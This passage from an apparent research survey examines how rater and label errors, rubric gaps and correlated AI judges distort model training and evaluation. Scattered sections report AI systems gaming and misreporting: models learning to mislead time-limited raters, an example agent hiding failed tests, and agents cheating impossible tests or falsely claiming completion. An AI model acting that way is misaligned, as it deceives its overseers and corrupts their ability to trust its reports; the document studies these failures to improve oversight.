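Raters may also lack a settled preference for the label to record. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of AI replies and choose the better one. Four times per person, the next page presented the rejected reply as the person's choice and asked them to justify it. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant chose a reply explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of a link with the planet Venus. After the swap, the same person praised the other reply, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate.

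The 91% figure is not an error rate for preference labels, because annotation companies don't swap people's choices. The page also showed only one reply, so participants had nothing to compare it with. Nine people who had objected to none of the swaps later described the trick in a questionnaire, so some may have noticed without saying so. The finding does make asking raters for their reasons a weaker check, because people can give fluent reasons for a choice they never made. Participants also agreed with the data set's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%.

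AI raters had different weaknesses. Wu told fifteen models, in a neutral tone, that they had chosen the reply they had actually rejected. Nine almost never accepted this false claim, while the other six accepted it 4 to 33% of the time. One of the nine accepted it 52% of the time if it had earlier given its choice without reasons. When openly pressured to change their choice, models typically did so 91% of the time.

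Wu then trained reward models after reversing a random share of the labels. For a small model, the average gap between the rewards for chosen and rejected replies halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, compared with about 33% for a larger model. Developers usually look instead at the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, which fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed.

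The Bradley–Terry formula explains the difference. Suppose raters prefer reply A to reply B 75% of the time, a reward gap of 1.10. Reversing a random 20% of the labels lowers A's share of wins to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% and the gap to 0.62. The gap shrinks by almost half, but the reward model still ranks A first, and the usual measure counts only the ranking.

The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Raters probably make most of their mistakes on close comparisons, so their errors may do more damage than the same number of random ones.

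To see how this affects a model's answers, Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and selected the reply that each reward model scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected replies. When half of the labels were reversed, and so carried no information, the selected replies were no better than random ones. The top score from the model trained on those reversed labels still rose as the number of replies increased, but this is no evidence of better answers, because the highest of 64 scores is always at least as high as the highest of the first 32.

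Wu chose which labels to reverse either at random or by the size of the reward gap, so none of these tests introduced errors confined to one kind of question. The "clean" labels were ordinary human choices that could contain blind spots of their own. The usual measure would not reveal a blind spot if the test comparisons came from the same raters, as in the earlier example.

### Rating the same thing twice

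Giving raters the same comparison twice is a simple check that can reveal random errors but not errors a rater repeats. Suppose two raters each judge 100 comparisons twice and are right 80% of the time. One makes errors at random, so the two rounds disagree on about 32 comparisons (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 100). The other has a blind spot covering 20 comparisons and gets those wrong both times, so the two rounds match and the check finds no errors.

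Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two public data sets for people who contradicted themselves by scoring two very similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people rated AI replies, this happened in 136 of 683 pairs. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was, they contradicted themselves in 240 of 673 pairs.

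The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem. It comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them one request really was more harmful than the other. For the three pairs in which both requests meant the same thing, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safeguards and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

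Inattention could explain some of these contradictions, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that they persisted among people who passed attention checks. Repeated questions can reveal these errors whatever their cause.

Removing the more inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency doesn't just cancel out. The consistent raters aren't necessarily right, since someone who gives every request a score of 100 never contradicts themselves. It is also unknown whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models. A person with a blind spot will pass every test of consistency, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass too.

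### Raters under strain

Some errors may last only as long as the working conditions that cause them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged exposure to distressing material changes which replies raters prefer. When a user is in distress, strained raters may prefer a reply that offers immediate, unconditional comfort to one that soon turns to practical help. This is a hypothesis, since there is evidence of strain among content moderators but none yet that it affects preference labels.

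If raters produce a share f of the labels under strain, and strain raises their chance of preferring one kind of reply by d, the overall preference shifts by f × d. With f at 20% and d at 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%, and adding more raters doesn't reduce the shift. Shared working conditions also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

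Training can enlarge even a 3-point shift. The shift adds 0.12 to the reward gap between the two replies. With the penalty weight of 0.1 used in an earlier example, a language model that began by giving both replies equally often would end up giving the favoured one 77% of the time.

The proposed audit uses records that a developer may already have, such as timestamps, session length, the share of distressing prompts a rater has recently seen, and the dates when instructions or contractors changed. If raters' preferences vary with these factors after controlling for topic and model version, the raters' condition is a plausible cause. Outsiders without these records could compare finished models and check whether extra comforting appears mainly in replies to distressed users. That would be weaker evidence, because a company may have made its model comforting on purpose.

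The audit checks for changes, so it would miss an effect of the strain that was equally strong in all raters throughout the work. Such an effect would act like any other blind spot.

### Training a model to please its raters

Ratings also shape the answers that raters see next. Training on the ratings makes the mistakes that raters catch rarer, but it doesn't penalize the ones they miss.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 400 are wrong. Raters catch 90% of the 360 ordinary mistakes but none of the 40 that fall in their blind spot. They therefore approve 600 right answers, 36 ordinary mistakes and 40 blind-spot mistakes. The blind-spot share rises from a tenth of all mistakes to more than half of the approved ones. A model trained to give approved answers will be wrong less often, but most of its remaining mistakes will be ones its raters can't see. If the wrong answers in the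 blind spot also look better than the right ones, training can make them much more common.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard form of preference training, and reported that it made models better at convincing people who had limited time, but no better at the tasks. They also reported that the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about long stories and by 18.3% for computer programs.

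Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the experiment's code and described them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the story task, the reward model was never given the story, so it could only reward answers that sounded right. The code also cut the stories so short that, in about 86 to 88% of cases, the language model could not have worked out the answer either.

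Chandna and colleagues then repeated one version of the story task with a newer language model, and let both it and the reward model see the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, the reward had risen while accuracy fell slightly. This did not happen in the repeat, even when they cut the story as in the original, although accuracy then remained close to chance. The original result therefore also depended on other details, possibly including the older model. They did not repeat the part of the study that used human judges.

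Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that real raters don't have time to read long documents either, and that common training software also cuts texts short. This is a reasonable defence of hiding the story from the reward model, but a weaker one of hiding most of it from the language model, because training then gave that model little reward for trying to answer correctly.

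The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead. Its critics agree that the incentive to mislead exists, and say it has already led models to mislead in products trained on users' reactions rather than hired raters' judgments.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that preference training increased the share of answers with the top rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a marketplace test set, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. On political questions, these increased by about 4 to 10%. The results show that approval and misleading language rose together, but not that evaluators preferred the answers because they were misleading.

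### Raters who see only part of the work

Careful raters can also be wrong about things they never see. An AI agent may work on a computer for hours, while its rater sees only a final report. Even if the rater reasons sensibly from that report, training rewards the agent for what the rater *believes* it achieved.

Call the average benefit of the agent's behaviour its true value, and the benefit that raters infer from what they see its believed value. Then

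believed value − true value = overestimate − underestimate

The overestimate is the average amount by which raters think too well of the work, counting zero whenever they don't. The underestimate is the average amount by which they think too badly of it. Replacing the best behaviour with the one that looks best raises the believed value relative to the true value, unless the two behaviours have the same true value and the same believed value. The left side of the equation therefore grows, and the right side must grow with it, so raters must overestimate the work more, underestimate it less, or both.

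An invented example shows both possibilities.

| What an agent does when asked to repair software | True value | Believed value |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs most faults and reports briefly | 8 | 7 |
| Repairs slightly fewer and documents every repair | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Repairs fewer still and hides the failed tests | 6 | 9 |

The brief report makes raters underestimate the work by 1. Documenting every repair removes the underestimate but uses time that the agent could have spent on repairs. Hiding the failed tests is the worst option, but it makes raters overestimate the work by 3 and earns the most reward.

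More raters would not help if they all saw the same report, but the developer could show them more of the work. A developer who knew exactly what raters assume about the hidden part could also correct some of the error mathematically, though nobody is likely to know this. Those assumptions are fixed in the argument, but in practice, raters who discovered that agents hide failed tests would start to distrust clean reports, and agents would gain less by hiding failures.

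### AI systems that do safety research

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems act as people intend, and one proposal is to have AI agents do more and more of it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute warn that this could produce convincing but false assurances that a new model is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

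The argument concerns tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about a model's behaviour in the real world. If developers train agents on human approval of such work, the remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers tend to miss, and similar reviewers will then check the results. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, and produce more work than reviewers have time to read.

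Combining sound studies can still give a misleading result. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all ten miss it about once in 1,000 times. If there is a 10% chance that all ten fail together because they rest on the same false assumption, they all miss it more than 10% of the time. Studies run by copies of one AI system may well share assumptions, because the copies have the same training. In most sciences later results expose such errors, but here the error might become apparent only after a company had released the dangerous model.

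Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents already misreport their work. On impossible programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. The testers caught these cases, so the results show that agents make such errors but don't show that reviewers miss them.

A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, thinks slow progress is a greater danger than false confidence. The commenter expects people who know that AI-written research is unreliable to trust it less, so millions of AI-written papers might persuade them no more than thousands of human ones. Recchia and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because participants knew that GPT-4 was sometimes wrong and still became more confident in its mistakes.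 Professional researchers may be more sceptical than freelancers. But general distrust would not help them identify which results are wrong, and training on approval tends to remove the signs of error they would need.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already made a more hopeful case in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He argues that much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Companies will also want to automate other kinds of research, where they will face similar problems and have good reason to work on solving them. Carlsmith concedes that mistakes in other fields may matter less and that the solutions may come too late. Bowkis and colleagues accept that some tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, are easy to check. They are concerned that, even when the code is good, people may misjudge what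 the results imply about a more capable model.

Another commenter, who tests AI in physical machines, argues that part of this judgment can be turned into a measurement. Developers can list the situations that matter, record which ones their tests have covered, and keep looking for kinds they have missed. The commenter accepts that this would not help with combining related evidence, or with a model that behaves differently during tests.

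Researchers could measure how often reviewers miss serious errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts, with AI help, either problems that experts can already judge or research problems solved too recently for the AI system to have learned the answer. They also suggest having one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with its own AI help, tries to find them.

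## Audits of existing datasets, rubrics and answer keys

Many developers use labels, rubrics or answer keys that other people made. They can audit these by having a person or model recheck a sample. Such audits often find errors, but they can reveal a blind spot only if the checker doesn't share it.

### Rereading chest X-ray labels

MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, two large public collections of chest X-rays, get their labels from software that reads radiologists' written reports. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan had two radiologists check 120 images from each collection, 20 for each of six labels. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in both collections.

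| Label | Agreement in MIMIC-CXR (two radiologists) | Agreement in CheXpert (two radiologists) |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85% and 80% | 85% and 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80% and 95% | 50% and 65% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 55% and 70% | 70% and 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45% and 40% | 35% and 15% |
| Collapsed lung | 30% and 40% | 20% and 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15% and 30% | 30% and 40% |

The overall figure exaggerates how many labels are wrong. The sample contained equal numbers of "no finding" and "lung cancer" labels, but "no finding" was 11 times as common in the MIMIC-CXR images that the researchers used, so a random sample would probably have shown more agreement. On a radiologist's advice, the researchers had also changed the collections' "lung lesion" label to "lung cancer". Not every lesion is a cancer, so the new name may explain some of the disagreement.

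The two radiologists disagreed with each other about one label in five. In most of these cases, one accepted the label and the other saw nothing abnormal or couldn't make out the disease.

Both collections include the original reports, so Rafferty and colleagues could compare them with the disputed labels. The reports agreed with the radiologists on 64 of 70 disputed CheXpert images, and on 82% or 86% of disputed MIMIC-CXR images, depending on which of the paper's inconsistent totals is right. Most of the wrong labels therefore came from the software. In one example, a radiologist had written that there was nothing to suggest pneumonia, but the software labeled the image "pneumonia".

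The audit was good at finding such clerical errors, but it could not have found a blind spot, because the radiologists who checked the labels had similar training to those who wrote the reports and looked at the same images. If radiologists generally overlook some type of tumour, it will be missing from the report, the label and the second reading, and the audit will count the label as correct.

### Errors that no criterion covers

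HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. An AI model grades each answer, and the score is the share of the available points that the answer earns.

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for recommending paracetamol, 3 for telling the patient to see a doctor if the fever lasts, and 2 for clear language. An answer that does all three scores 10 out of 10. If someone changes the dose in that answer to a hundred times the safe amount, it still scores 10 because it meets all three criteria.

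The physicians could add a criterion about the dose, but they would have to do the same for every fact that an answer might get wrong, including facts they never expected a model to mention. A general criterion such as "the answer is medically accurate" covers all of these facts, but the grader then has to identify errors using only its own knowledge.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had an OpenAI model answer medical questions and another model insert one error into each answer. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, dangerous drug combinations and invented studies. A grader then scored the original and altered answers against the same rubric. The study used HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench.

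In all three collections, the two versions most often got the same score. On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher 60% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. On HealthBench Professional, the rate was close to chance. Its rubrics have about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven in HealthBench, so fewer of them mention the fact altered by the error.

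A separate test with 490 pairs of right and wrong answers supports this explanation. With detailed rubrics, only 3.6% of the hardest pairs had tied scores, but the share rose to 39% when Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts.

Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors and medical students, assessed 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of their judgments, the inserted error would have changed the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 69% of the pairs. They disagreed mostly about invented evidence, overconfidence, unsupported extra diagnoses and unnecessary urgency, and agreed on 84% of the rest. Reviewers were in strong agreement that wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds could change a patient's care, yet the rubric scores were especially poor at revealing these errors.

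The grader did better when Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each type of error, catching 91% of the invented evidence and 62% of the wrong treatments. But it also rejected real studies, especially those published after its training data ended.

The researchers also had a model search for evidence on every claim in an answer. They used 380 pairs in which the rubrics had given the original answer and the version with an inserted error the same score. The model flagged the inserted error in about 78% of the pairs, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been correct.

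A true blind spot would be harder to find than these errors. The physicians left out the dose because they did not expect a model to get it wrong, and any of them would recognise the mistake if they saw it. If physicians share a false belief, they may write it into the rubric, and a correct answer that contradicts it will lose points. Adding criteria from the same physicians would not help, but searching for evidence might, if someone has already published the correction.

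### Criteria that combine or misdirect

The criteria that a rubric does contain can also distort scores. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) studied criteria that combine several requirements. If a criterion gives 6 points for mentioning *at least one* of three warning signs, an answer that mentions one gets all 6. Splitting the criterion into three worth 2 points each lowers that answer's score to 2. Splitting raises the score when the original criterion requires *all* three signs, because an answer that mentions two gets nothing before the split and 4 points after it.

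On HealthBench Professional, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points in the conversations that had them, while splitting the "all" criteria raised scores by 19 points, even though the answers being graded were the same. The ranking of six models did not change, so the rubric is safer for comparing models than for deciding whether one is good enough to use.

A combined criterion can be correct. If guidelines allow any of three drugs, an answer needs to recommend only one, and splitting the criterion into one per drug would penalize the answer for leaving out the other two. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that clinicians would have to decide which scoring is right.

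Five AI models checked the 1,135 criteria for other faults. By majority vote, the models judged that 56% of the criteria graded the wrong thing, rested on a wrong assumption or were needlessly strict. They also judged that 89% of the conversations lacked a criterion that the user's request implied.

These percentages are weak evidence because the models rarely flagged the same criteria and no clinician checked the faults they reported. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of models averaged between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the fault. The same models agreed much more, at 0.74 to 0.88, when they used the criteria to grade answers. Agreement among AI graders is therefore little evidence that a rubric is good, since they may all be applying the same bad criterion.

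### When a reward model contradicts its training data

Preference labels have no written criteria to inspect, but a developer can look for labels that a reward model fails to learn. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this with 160,800 pairs of AI replies published by Anthropic, each labelled with the reply a person preferred. It examined a small reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on these pairs. The model agreed with the person on 74% of the pairs, compared with 57% for an earlier version trained only on other data. In the remaining 26%, it gave the higher reward to the reply the person had rejected. These included 8% of all pairs, on which the earlier version had agreed with the person.

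Many of these labels may be wrong. The reward model learns from all the pairs together, so if raters usually prefer the less harmful reply and one of them picks the more harmful one, the model will still tend to score the less harmful reply higher. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo classify each reply as helpful or harmless, and its results give some support for this. It found no difference between the replies in 73% of the pairs. Where it did find one, its preference matched the label in 86% of the pairs on which both versions of the reward model agreed with the rater, but in only 34% of those on which neither did.

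The reward model may instead be wrong. It was small, and its scores depended partly on tone. When the researchers had another model reword a sample of replies without changing their meaning, the reward model's agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%. The only clear cause they found was a change in how positive the replies sounded. GPT-4 Turbo may have agreed with the reward model because they had learned similar misconceptions from their training text. Revel and colleagues also found that many of the paired replies were nearly indistinguishable, so in those cases neither the label nor the model has to be wrong.

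Someone has to read the disputed pairs to find out which interpretation is right, and this works only for labels that conflict with the rest. If 95 of 100 labels on some kind of question favour the wrong answer, the reward model will learn to favour it too, and the five labels it contradicts will be the correct ones. A developer who cleaned the data by deleting every conflicting label would delete the only evidence of the blind spot.

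### AI models as second readers

A capable AI model can work out answers itself as well as point out unusual labels. If its answer differs from the answer key, the key may be wrong. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model to criticise other models' answers, and it found errors in training data that people had rated flawless.

When a model points to a faulty step in a calculation, a specialist can redo that step without having to trust the model or the original solution. People can't settle many medical questions this way, and AI models can also miss errors in medical data. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of about 534,000 medical questions with AI-written answers, made for training language models. A clinician read 60 items from an early version and rejected 10. The researchers changed their process and then had two Google models check samples of 200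 items from each part of the set. The models flagged about 10 to 12% of the items, but they found only 3 of 6 factual errors and 1 of 4 hallucinations (false claims that a model made up). These numbers are too small to give a precise detection rate, but they are a reason not to treat an item as correct just because an AI model found nothing wrong with it.

Some judgments are difficult for clinicians too. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used an online platform where clinicians compared pairs of AI answers for safety. The clinicians' agreement with one another was only 0.31, on the same scale from chance to perfect agreement. An AI judge agreed with the clinicians about as much as they agreed with one another. When experts agree this little, an AI model's disagreement with one expert's label is weak evidence that the label is wrong.

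Checking only the questions where a model disagrees with the answer key also misses the errors they share. Suppose a key for 1,000 questions contains 50 errors, and a model answers 40 of those questions correctly but gives the key's wrong answer on the other 10. Investigating every disagreement would reveal the 40 errors, but the corrected key would still mark the model's 10 wrong answers as correct. If the model had learned most of the key's errors from the same textbooks as the experts, the audit could easily find only 10 errors and miss 40.

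### Judges that share the mistakes they are judging

Using a second AI model as a judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Goel and colleagues, cited earlier for their work on weak supervisors, also tested nine models as judges of 39 others. The judges marked written answers to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Separately, the researchers gave all the models multiple-choice versions of the questions to measure each model's accuracy and how similar its answers were to each judge's.

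Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

On questions with two possible answers, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version of the measure also accounts for how confident the models are and whether they choose the same wrong answer.

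The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because more accurate models also tended to resemble the judges more. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Meta model 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Meta model 51%.

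So a developer can't remove this bias just by preventing models from judging their own answers. A model from another company may still accept an error because it would have made the same one.

Better models may make the problem worse. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer evidence points the same way. Hossain and colleagues reported in 2026 that three leading models from different companies were together equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges.

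Neither study shows why the errors are similar. A plausible reason is that companies train their models on much of the same text, including the experts' own writing. An AI reader is therefore most useful for finding errors that contradict what is already in print, such as a calculation mistake or a misread report. It is least reliable where the textbooks are wrong, unless it can work out the right answer from other evidence.

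### Records that make an audit possible

Rafferty and colleagues could trace most of the wrong X-ray labels to software because MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert include the radiologists' reports. Neither the reports nor the labeling software for ChestX-ray14, another well-known collection, is public. An auditor who finds a wrong label there can't tell whether the radiologist or the software made the mistake, and so doesn't know which other labels to suspect.

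STANDING Together, an international project on health data, tries to make such information standard. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the project's 29 recommendations, to which more than 350 people in 58 countries contributed. The recommendations are voluntary, though regulators and funders could require them.

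Several of the recommendations would help someone who suspects faulty labels. The people who compile a dataset should:

- describe known and expected errors and biases, and disclose a possible problem when they are unsure whether it matters
- explain how human observers, devices and software may have introduced bias, and whether measurements are less certain for some groups
- say what they changed and why, and where possible provide the original data as well
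- consider how their own assumptions may have affected what they collected and how they sorted it.

People can't disclose a blind spot they don't know they have, but they can describe how the data was produced, which may let someone else find it. A hospital that believes its stroke labels are accurate can still record which dizzy patients had a scan. A researcher could later use that record to separate patients whose scans were clear from those who never had one.

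The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases in their data that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Systems count as high-risk based on how people use them. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, point out that the rules don't specify how to look for these biases. They propose a "data bias profile", a short set of measurements to publish with a dataset, though the Act doesn't require one.

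Their experiments give a reason to include labels in the profile. They trained models on chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14 and tested them against the collection's original labels. Before the researchers changed any labels, the models' disease detection rates for men and women differed by 1 percentage point. When they relabeled 20% of the women with disease as healthy in the training data, the gap grew to 9 points, and with 80% relabeled it reached 40. Removing all the women from the training data produced a gap of 6 points, so at least in this collection, wrong labels for women widened the gap more than leaving women out.

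The first of the profile's three measurements compares the sizes of two groups, and the second measures how easily a model can tell which group a person belongs to. The third, for label bias, compares how well a model separates people labeled positive from those labeled negative in each group. In most of the datasets tested, this measurement rose as the researchers randomly changed more of one group's labels.

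A blind spot could leave the measured label bias at zero. In the clinic example, every doctor misses the 40 patients with an unusual form of the disease. Suppose all 40 are women and the other labels are correct. A model that recognises the unusual form can learn to predict the doctors' labels perfectly for both women and men. It then separates patients labelled "ill" from those labelled "healthy" equally well in both groups, so the profile shows no label bias.

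Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements may not distinguish biased labels from real differences between groups. They recommend collecting more than one kind of label for each person, such as a diagnosis and a test result, so that an auditor can compare them. In the clinic, a laboratory test that doesn't depend on the doctors' opinion would reveal the 40 missed women, but a second doctor's diagnosis would not.

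## How to audit preference labels for shared errors

Before looking for shared errors in preference labels, a developer has to decide what counts as an error. A diagnosis is wrong if the patient has some other disease, but a preference label only records which of two answers a rater liked better. Raters are seldom wrong about what they liked, though the label can still be a poor guide to which answer *is* better.

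### What can be wrong with a preference

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about sudden dizziness. One reply explains that the cause is usually harmless and suggests exercises for the inner ear. The other gives the same explanation and adds a list of warning signs for stroke. A rater prefers the first reply.

A reply may contain a factual mistake the rater didn't notice, such as an exercise with the steps in the wrong order. An audit can find such mistakes by checking the reply against something other than the rater's opinion. For example, auditors can run a program, look for a quotation in its source, or have a specialist look up a dose.

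Both replies may also be accurate, but the rater might switch to the second after learning that dizziness is sometimes the only symptom of a stroke. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) warns that a model can end up trained on its supervisor's "immediate, superficial volition" when the supervisor would want something else after more thought. An audit can partly detect this sort of error by giving raters the missing information. But it is hard to say when a rater knows enough, and looking things up can make people more confident in wrong answers, as it did for the freelancers tested by Recchia and colleagues. If a rater switches, the information mattered, but the new choice isn't necessarily better.

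The rater may also be weighing things that no test can measure. A list of stroke symptoms will frighten many people with harmless dizziness and may save a few who are having a stroke. How much fear to accept for each stroke caught early is a question of values. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists "plural and contested values" separately from biased judgment among five weak points in human supervision of AI. An audit can show which raters disagree and whether they resemble the people who will use the model, but it can't show that either side is wrong.

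Errors in values that all the raters share are even harder to detect. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists "moral blind spots" as a cause of systematic error in human ratings, which implies that a shared value can be mistaken. But on a moral question, an auditor has no independent answer to check the labels against, because any answer depends on somebody's moral judgment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by limiting its argument to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgments.

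A developer can partly separate factual errors from preferences about tone by asking raters which reply is more accurate as well as which they prefer. If a rater calls the first reply more accurate and a specialist finds a mistake in it, the error is factual. If the rater considers both accurate and prefers the first because it is calmer, checking the facts again won't help.

### Medical checks applied to ratings

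Each of the medical checks has a rough counterpart for preference labels.

| Check in medicine | Counterpart for preference labels | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the same blood test or scan | Carefully re-check a random sample of labels | Costly, and the checkers may share the raters' blind spot |
| Follow patients after the decision | Find out whether the code or advice worked | Slow, and people rarely try the answer the rater rejected |
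| Compare doctors who see similar patients | Assign raters to comparisons at random | Can't reveal an error that every rater makes |
| Ask patients about their pain | Ask the users affected by the answer | Users may be happy with an answer that misled them |
| Plant known errors in the labels | Hide comparisons with known right answers among the ordinary ones | Covers only errors that somebody already knows about |

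A re-check is worth doing only if it uses a different method. Blood tests revealed missed anaemia because the results didn't depend on a doctor's opinion. For the dizziness replies, a specialist would look up the evidence for each claim and for anything important the replies leave out. A more senior rater who only reads the two replies and picks one has much the same information as the first rater and may make the same mistake.

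Checking labels against outcomes works best for code, because a developer can run both programs, including the one the rater rejected. Suppose raters compare 500 pairs of programs, each with one that works and one that doesn't. If the raters choose the broken program 60 times, the developer can look for what those 60 have in common. Perhaps 45 of them handle time zones incorrectly. Tests catch this error only if they cover time zones, and programmers who overlook time zones when rating code may also overlook them when writing tests. Bug reports from later use can reveal what the tests missed.

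Advice is harder to follow up. A person usually receives one reply and acts on it, so nobody learns what would have happened if they had received the other reply. Someone who follows bad advice and recovers anyway has no reason to report it, like the patient with a missed stroke who never returns to the hospital.

Random assignment makes raters comparable, as near-random arrival did for emergency-room shifts, so a developer can tell which raters are unusually strict or lenient. The developer can also randomise what raters know. Suppose 200 raters see only the two dizziness replies, while another 200 also see a specialist's note about stroke. If 70% of the first group and 45% of the second prefer the reassuring reply, the note lowered that preference by about 25 percentage points, give or take 9. This test can reveal an error that every uninformed rater makes, which comparing those raters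 with one another can't. However, somebody must first think of the missing information, and a persuasive but wrong note could have the same effect.

Users know better than any rater whether they understood a reply and whether it addressed their problem. They are less reliable on whether a dose was safe or a legal claim was true. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers can use people's interactions with AI systems for further training, so a mistaken report can also spread. Asking users again after a few weeks would help with mistakes that become obvious in that time, but not with the rest.

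### Planting known cases

Planted cases are the only check in the table that directly measures how much the raters miss. The developer collects comparisons for which specialists have established the right answer, hides them among the ordinary ones, and counts how often raters choose the wrong answer. The developer can also test whether a feature other than accuracy, such as length, sways the raters by adding it to the right answer in some comparisons and to the wrong answer in others. If raters choose both right and wrong answers more often when they are longer, they are rewarding length regardless of accuracy.

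*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test judges of AI debates, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides who is right. Each of 369 participants judged one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to make them longer, fill them with jargon, include logical fallacies or exploit first impressions. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.

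The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the study had too few participants to establish an effect for any single technique.

Ordinary rhetoric would probably have a smaller effect. Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and moved none in the opposite direction. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out a fallacy. AI systems trained to win debates would learn which tricks work on people, but their opponents would learn to expose those tricks, and the experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

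Good results on planted cases may not apply to the labels a developer is worried about. Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing human judgments with the truth in fields such as maths, but warn that the results may not carry over to fields where nobody can verify the answer. In those fields, a developer can check whether judges fall for known biases, but the planted cases would test for a blind spot nobody has noticed only by luck.

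### How many labels to re-check

Let q be the chance that re-checking one label reveals a blind-spot error. If the re-checks are independent, then

chance of finding at least one error in n re-checks = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

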